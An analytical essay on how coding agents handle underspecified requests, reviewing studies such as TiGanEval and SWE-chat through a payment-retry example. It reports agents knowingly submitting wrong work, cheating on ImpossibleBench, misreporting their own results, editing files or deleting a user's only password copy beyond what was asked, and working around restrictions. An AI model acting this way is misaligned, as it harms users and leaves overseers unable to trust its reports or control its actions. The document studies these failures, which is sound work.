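Trinh and colleagues saw older models hand in work despite signs that it was wrong. They examined 20 database attempts in which Claude Opus 4.6 had nobody to ask and had pursued the wrong goal or knowingly submitted bad work. In nine of them, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The figure was eight out of 20 when it could ask the simulated colleague, so the option of asking made little difference. These samples are tiny, but they show that detecting a problem and telling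 someone about it are separate abilities. In ImpossibleBench, giving GPT-5 an explicit way to stop and flag a task sharply reduced its cheating, which suggests that agents need an acceptable way to finish without succeeding.

For most gaps in a specification, stating an assumption seems a better default than asking a question, because the user can read it in seconds and still correct it. A question is worth the interruption when the goal is unclear, a mistake would have serious consequences, or an action can't be undone. But a list of 40 assumptions would tire the user just as 40 questions would, so the agent also has to judge which ones she would want to know about.

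An agent also can't disclose an assumption it hasn't noticed. One HiL-Bench task asked for mentorship badges. GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind, with no sign in its reasoning that it had changed the request. A list of the agent's assumptions would not have included this change, though a person could have caught it by comparing the result with the original request.

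## Requirements the user does not know about

Sometimes the user can't answer an agent's question, but the agent could find the answer in the project's code, logs or records.

### A retry that charges customers twice

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a user whose checkout keeps timing out. She tells an agent, "Add a retry module to pay again", apparently assuming that a payment that times out has failed. The request logs show that the customer has usually been charged by then, and only the reply was lost.

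Suppose 100 payments time out, but 90 of them went through. Retrying all 100 charges those 90 customers twice. A better module first checks whether each order has already been charged. It marks those 90 orders as paid and retries the other 10, so every customer pays once.

The plain version does what the user asked. It would also pass the obvious test, in which the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, because that test contains the same assumption. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the user's domain knowledge is false.

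Asking the user is unlikely to help. If the agent asks whether to retry after every timeout, she will say yes. If it suspects that a timed-out payment might have gone through, it could ask her about that, but she may not know, and the agent can check the logs itself.

### How often could an agent work it out?

Liu and colleagues looked for such cases in a public collection of real coding sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built the collection, *SWE-chat*, from logs that open-source developers agreed to share. It now holds almost 18,000 sessions, in which agents rarely stop to ask for clarification.

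Annotators read 100 of these sessions, which averaged 17 user messages each. In 56%, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

The paper's abstract describes that 52% as inferable from the project, which is a little misleading. Annotators judged each requirement against everything in the session so far, including errors, so an agent could not necessarily have inferred half of the missing requirements before it started. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, and requirements are easier to predict in hindsight. The other 48% had to come from the user, who may have discovered some of them only by seeing the software as it was built, as Swartout and Balzer would have expected.

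### Five requirements, mostly unstated

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues released TiGanEval, a benchmark that measures how well agents infer requirements. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine-learning experiments. Claude Opus 5 converted fully specified tasks into incomplete ones, and people reviewed and repaired the results.

Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The opening instruction covers none of them in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can work out the rest from the code, records of past runs or its own experiments, but no file states them outright.

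In one task, the owner of a group of online services wants a nightly check for changed settings. He explains that the old script raised false alarms when servers reported their settings in a different order, so the new one must ignore order. He doesn't mention that the log needs a new entry when a problem clears up and later returns, though records of earlier runs show this.

Agents worked under three conditions:

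- In the full condition, the instruction states all five requirements.
- In the partial condition, the agent gets the incomplete instruction. Its prompt says that the owner's messages are evidence, that he may be wrong about causes, and that it should inspect the project.
- In the literal condition, the agent gets the same incomplete instruction, but its prompt says to treat this as the complete specification and infer nothing more.

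Writing r₁ to r₅ for the five requirements, each equal to 1 if the software meets it and 0 if not, the two measures are

score = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5

success = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

When the instruction is incomplete, the agent can submit its work up to four times. After each failure, a simulated user sees one consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and writes a new message. This user never sees the list of requirements. The table shows success rates for the eight strongest models.

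| Model | Literal, first try | Partial, first try | Partial, up to four tries | Full, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 11% | 28% | 63% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 19% | 25% | 61% | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 3% | 22% | 59% | 75% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6% | 19% | 45% | 83% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9% | 11% | 31% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 11% | 30% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 5% | 28% | 69% |
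| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 3% | 23% | 61% |

Replacing the full specification with a partial one lowered these models' first-try success rate by 53 to 67 points. Part of that drop comes from all-or-nothing scoring, since the average share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points. The tasks are also harder than ordinary work, because their opening instructions cover an average of 0.7 requirements out of five, whereas 44% of the real sessions began with a complete instruction. The table has no results for GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, and these took the top three places in *SWE-Clar*.

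On the first try, agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements in the partial condition than in the literal one. Liu and colleagues credit this gain to treating instructions as evidence. But the literal prompt forbids agents from using the project's records to infer requirements, a restriction few real users would impose. The study had no condition with an ordinary prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the advice to treat instructions as evidence adds to what agents do anyway.

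Requirements were harder to infer in research tasks. With the partial instruction, the eight models kept 56% to 81% of their full-condition score on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. Missing a software requirement often causes a visible failure when the agent runs the program, but an experiment with the wrong control group runs without an error, so the agent has to find the requirement by reading.

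### Why feedback and planning fell short

After four tries, success was still 16 to 47 points below the full condition. The design explains some of this gap. An agent that meets one requirement at first has four left, but the user reports only three failures before the last submission, so the agent must fix at least one unreported failure to succeed. After the first submission, no model met more than 18% of its remaining unstated requirements before the user raised them.

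The models also left many failures uncorrected after being told about them. They met 45% of the reported requirements by the next submission and another 15% by the one after, leaving 40% unmet. The same models met 84% of these when the instruction stated the rule, so most were within their ability.

Users report symptoms rather than the requirements behind them. In one task, a user complains that a program sometimes finishes with a web response without releasing the connection. The underlying rule is that the program must close each response exactly once, whether reading it finishes, fails or stops halfway, and must never read from it afterwards. If an agent fixes and tests only the reported case, the problem will appear solved even if the program still breaks the rule in other cases.

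On the nightly check, GPT-5.6 Luna met one requirement at first, then three, then four, then all five. It met one of them without any message about it. GPT-5.6 Sol met two at first and stayed at two. Its first repair removed the symptom the user had reported, but another symptom of the same fault appeared, and Sol then resubmitted unchanged work twice.

Liu and colleagues also tried a planning mode, in which the agent could read, experiment and ask questions but not edit anything until it had written a plan. The share of requirements met on the first try rose from 42% to 46% for Luna, but fell from 69% to 55% for Kimi K3 and from 66% to 55% for DeepSeek. Agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

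Nobody reviewed these plans, so the experiment gives little evidence about tools that show the plan to a person first. But review might not have helped much in the payment example, because a plan to retry every timed-out payment is what the user asked for, and she would probably approve it.

### Evidence that agents saw and did not use

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts from the partial condition, including some by four smaller models, and gave each one main cause:

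| Main cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent invented a rule in place of one the project documents, and defended it | 25 |
| The agent's own test run displayed the violation, but it changed nothing | 21 |
| It fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| It followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| It never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |
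| A repair broke a requirement the software had already met | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

A plain retry in the payment example would belong in the fourth row. Excessive obedience was therefore a fairly small part of the problem once the prompt had told agents to look further. In the two largest groups, the project documented the right rule or the agent's own test showed that something was wrong. Telling agents to investigate more would have helped little in those attempts, because the agents needed to revise their conclusions when the evidence contradicted them.

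### What the user wants and what she allows

The best argument for treating instructions as evidence is that obeying them literally can hurt the person who gave them, and in the payment example it also hurts customers who had no say. Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution*, where Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following" and should reflect people's deeper interests and intentions.

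But an instruction also defines what the agent may do. The user who asked for a retry has authorised a change to how checkout handles timeouts. The agent might see reasons in the same logs to refund earlier customers or switch payment companies, but she has not authorised it to do either.

Agents sometimes do more than a request asks for. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had a model take over the user's role partway through 100 real sessions and ask only questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 cases, compared with 15 for the next-highest model. In one case, it reasoned that the question "might be inviting a solution" and then edited a file. Kimi had met the second-highest share of requirements on its first try in TiGanEval, so the same tendency may help it there and lead to unrequested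 edits here, though one model can't establish that. The count may be slightly too high, since a person who checked ten of the verdicts agreed with seven, and in the other three the agent had changed only comments or documents.

Explicit limits help keep coding agents within their authority. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder. Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the request spelled out what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. The rate also depended on the software around the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of cases depending on the model, while the rates for three tools that were more permissive ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%.

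In one of those failures, a user asked Claude Code to clean up a folder, and it deleted everything inside, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. This complicates the objection, because inferring less would not have prevented the damage. A more careful agent would have inferred that the user needed that file. The missing requirement was a limit on the action she had requested, like the rule that each order is charged once, and an agent oversteps less when it infers such limits than when it infers new goals.

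Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found both kinds of mistake in 20,574 real sessions. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misread an underspecified request in about 12% of these episodes and gone beyond what the developer asked in 10%. The most common problem, at 38%, was breaking an explicit instruction. Training agents to treat every instruction as mere evidence could increase that figure.

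Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or took other actions it should not have. The company says the real-world impact was minimal.

Inferred requirements also make the work harder to check. A reviewer can compare a retry module with a request for retries, but if the agent has added a check for existing charges, the reviewer has to find out why it is there and whether the reason is sound. TiGanEval's evaluator has a list of the five true requirements, but nobody has such a list for an ordinary project. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge the general problem that relying on a model's judgement instead of fixed rules makes its behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

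### Showing the evidence

One reply is that an agent should act on an unstated requirement only if it can point to evidence for it, and should tell the user what it inferred. In the payment example, it could report that 90 of the 100 timed-out payments in the logs had gone through, so the new module checks for an existing charge before retrying. The user can verify this by opening a few of those entries. She can then validate the requirement, and the reviewer can see why the agent added code that nobody requested.

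This seems right for limits on work the user has already asked for. It is less convincing for new actions, because evidence that something is wrong does not establish who may fix it or how. Dubray had good evidence that the restaurant's software could charge customers for cancelled sales, but the owner rejected a repair that issued refunds automatically. In such cases, the agent should report the problem and leave the decision to the owner.

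Project records can also mislead an agent, because they include mistakes such as the restaurant's underpaid order. TiGanEval avoids this problem because its reviewers ensured that the evidence pointed to one correct behaviour for every requirement. Its score counts only the five requirements, so an unrequested addition doesn't lower the score unless it breaks one of them, and telling the user what the agent inferred doesn't raise it.

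Disclosure depends on the agent reporting accurately, but in 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent misreported its own work, often by claiming success too early. The evidence is therefore more reliable than the agent's summary of it. If the agent links each inferred requirement to specific log entries, or to a test that reproduces the double charge, the user can check the requirement without relying on the agent's account.
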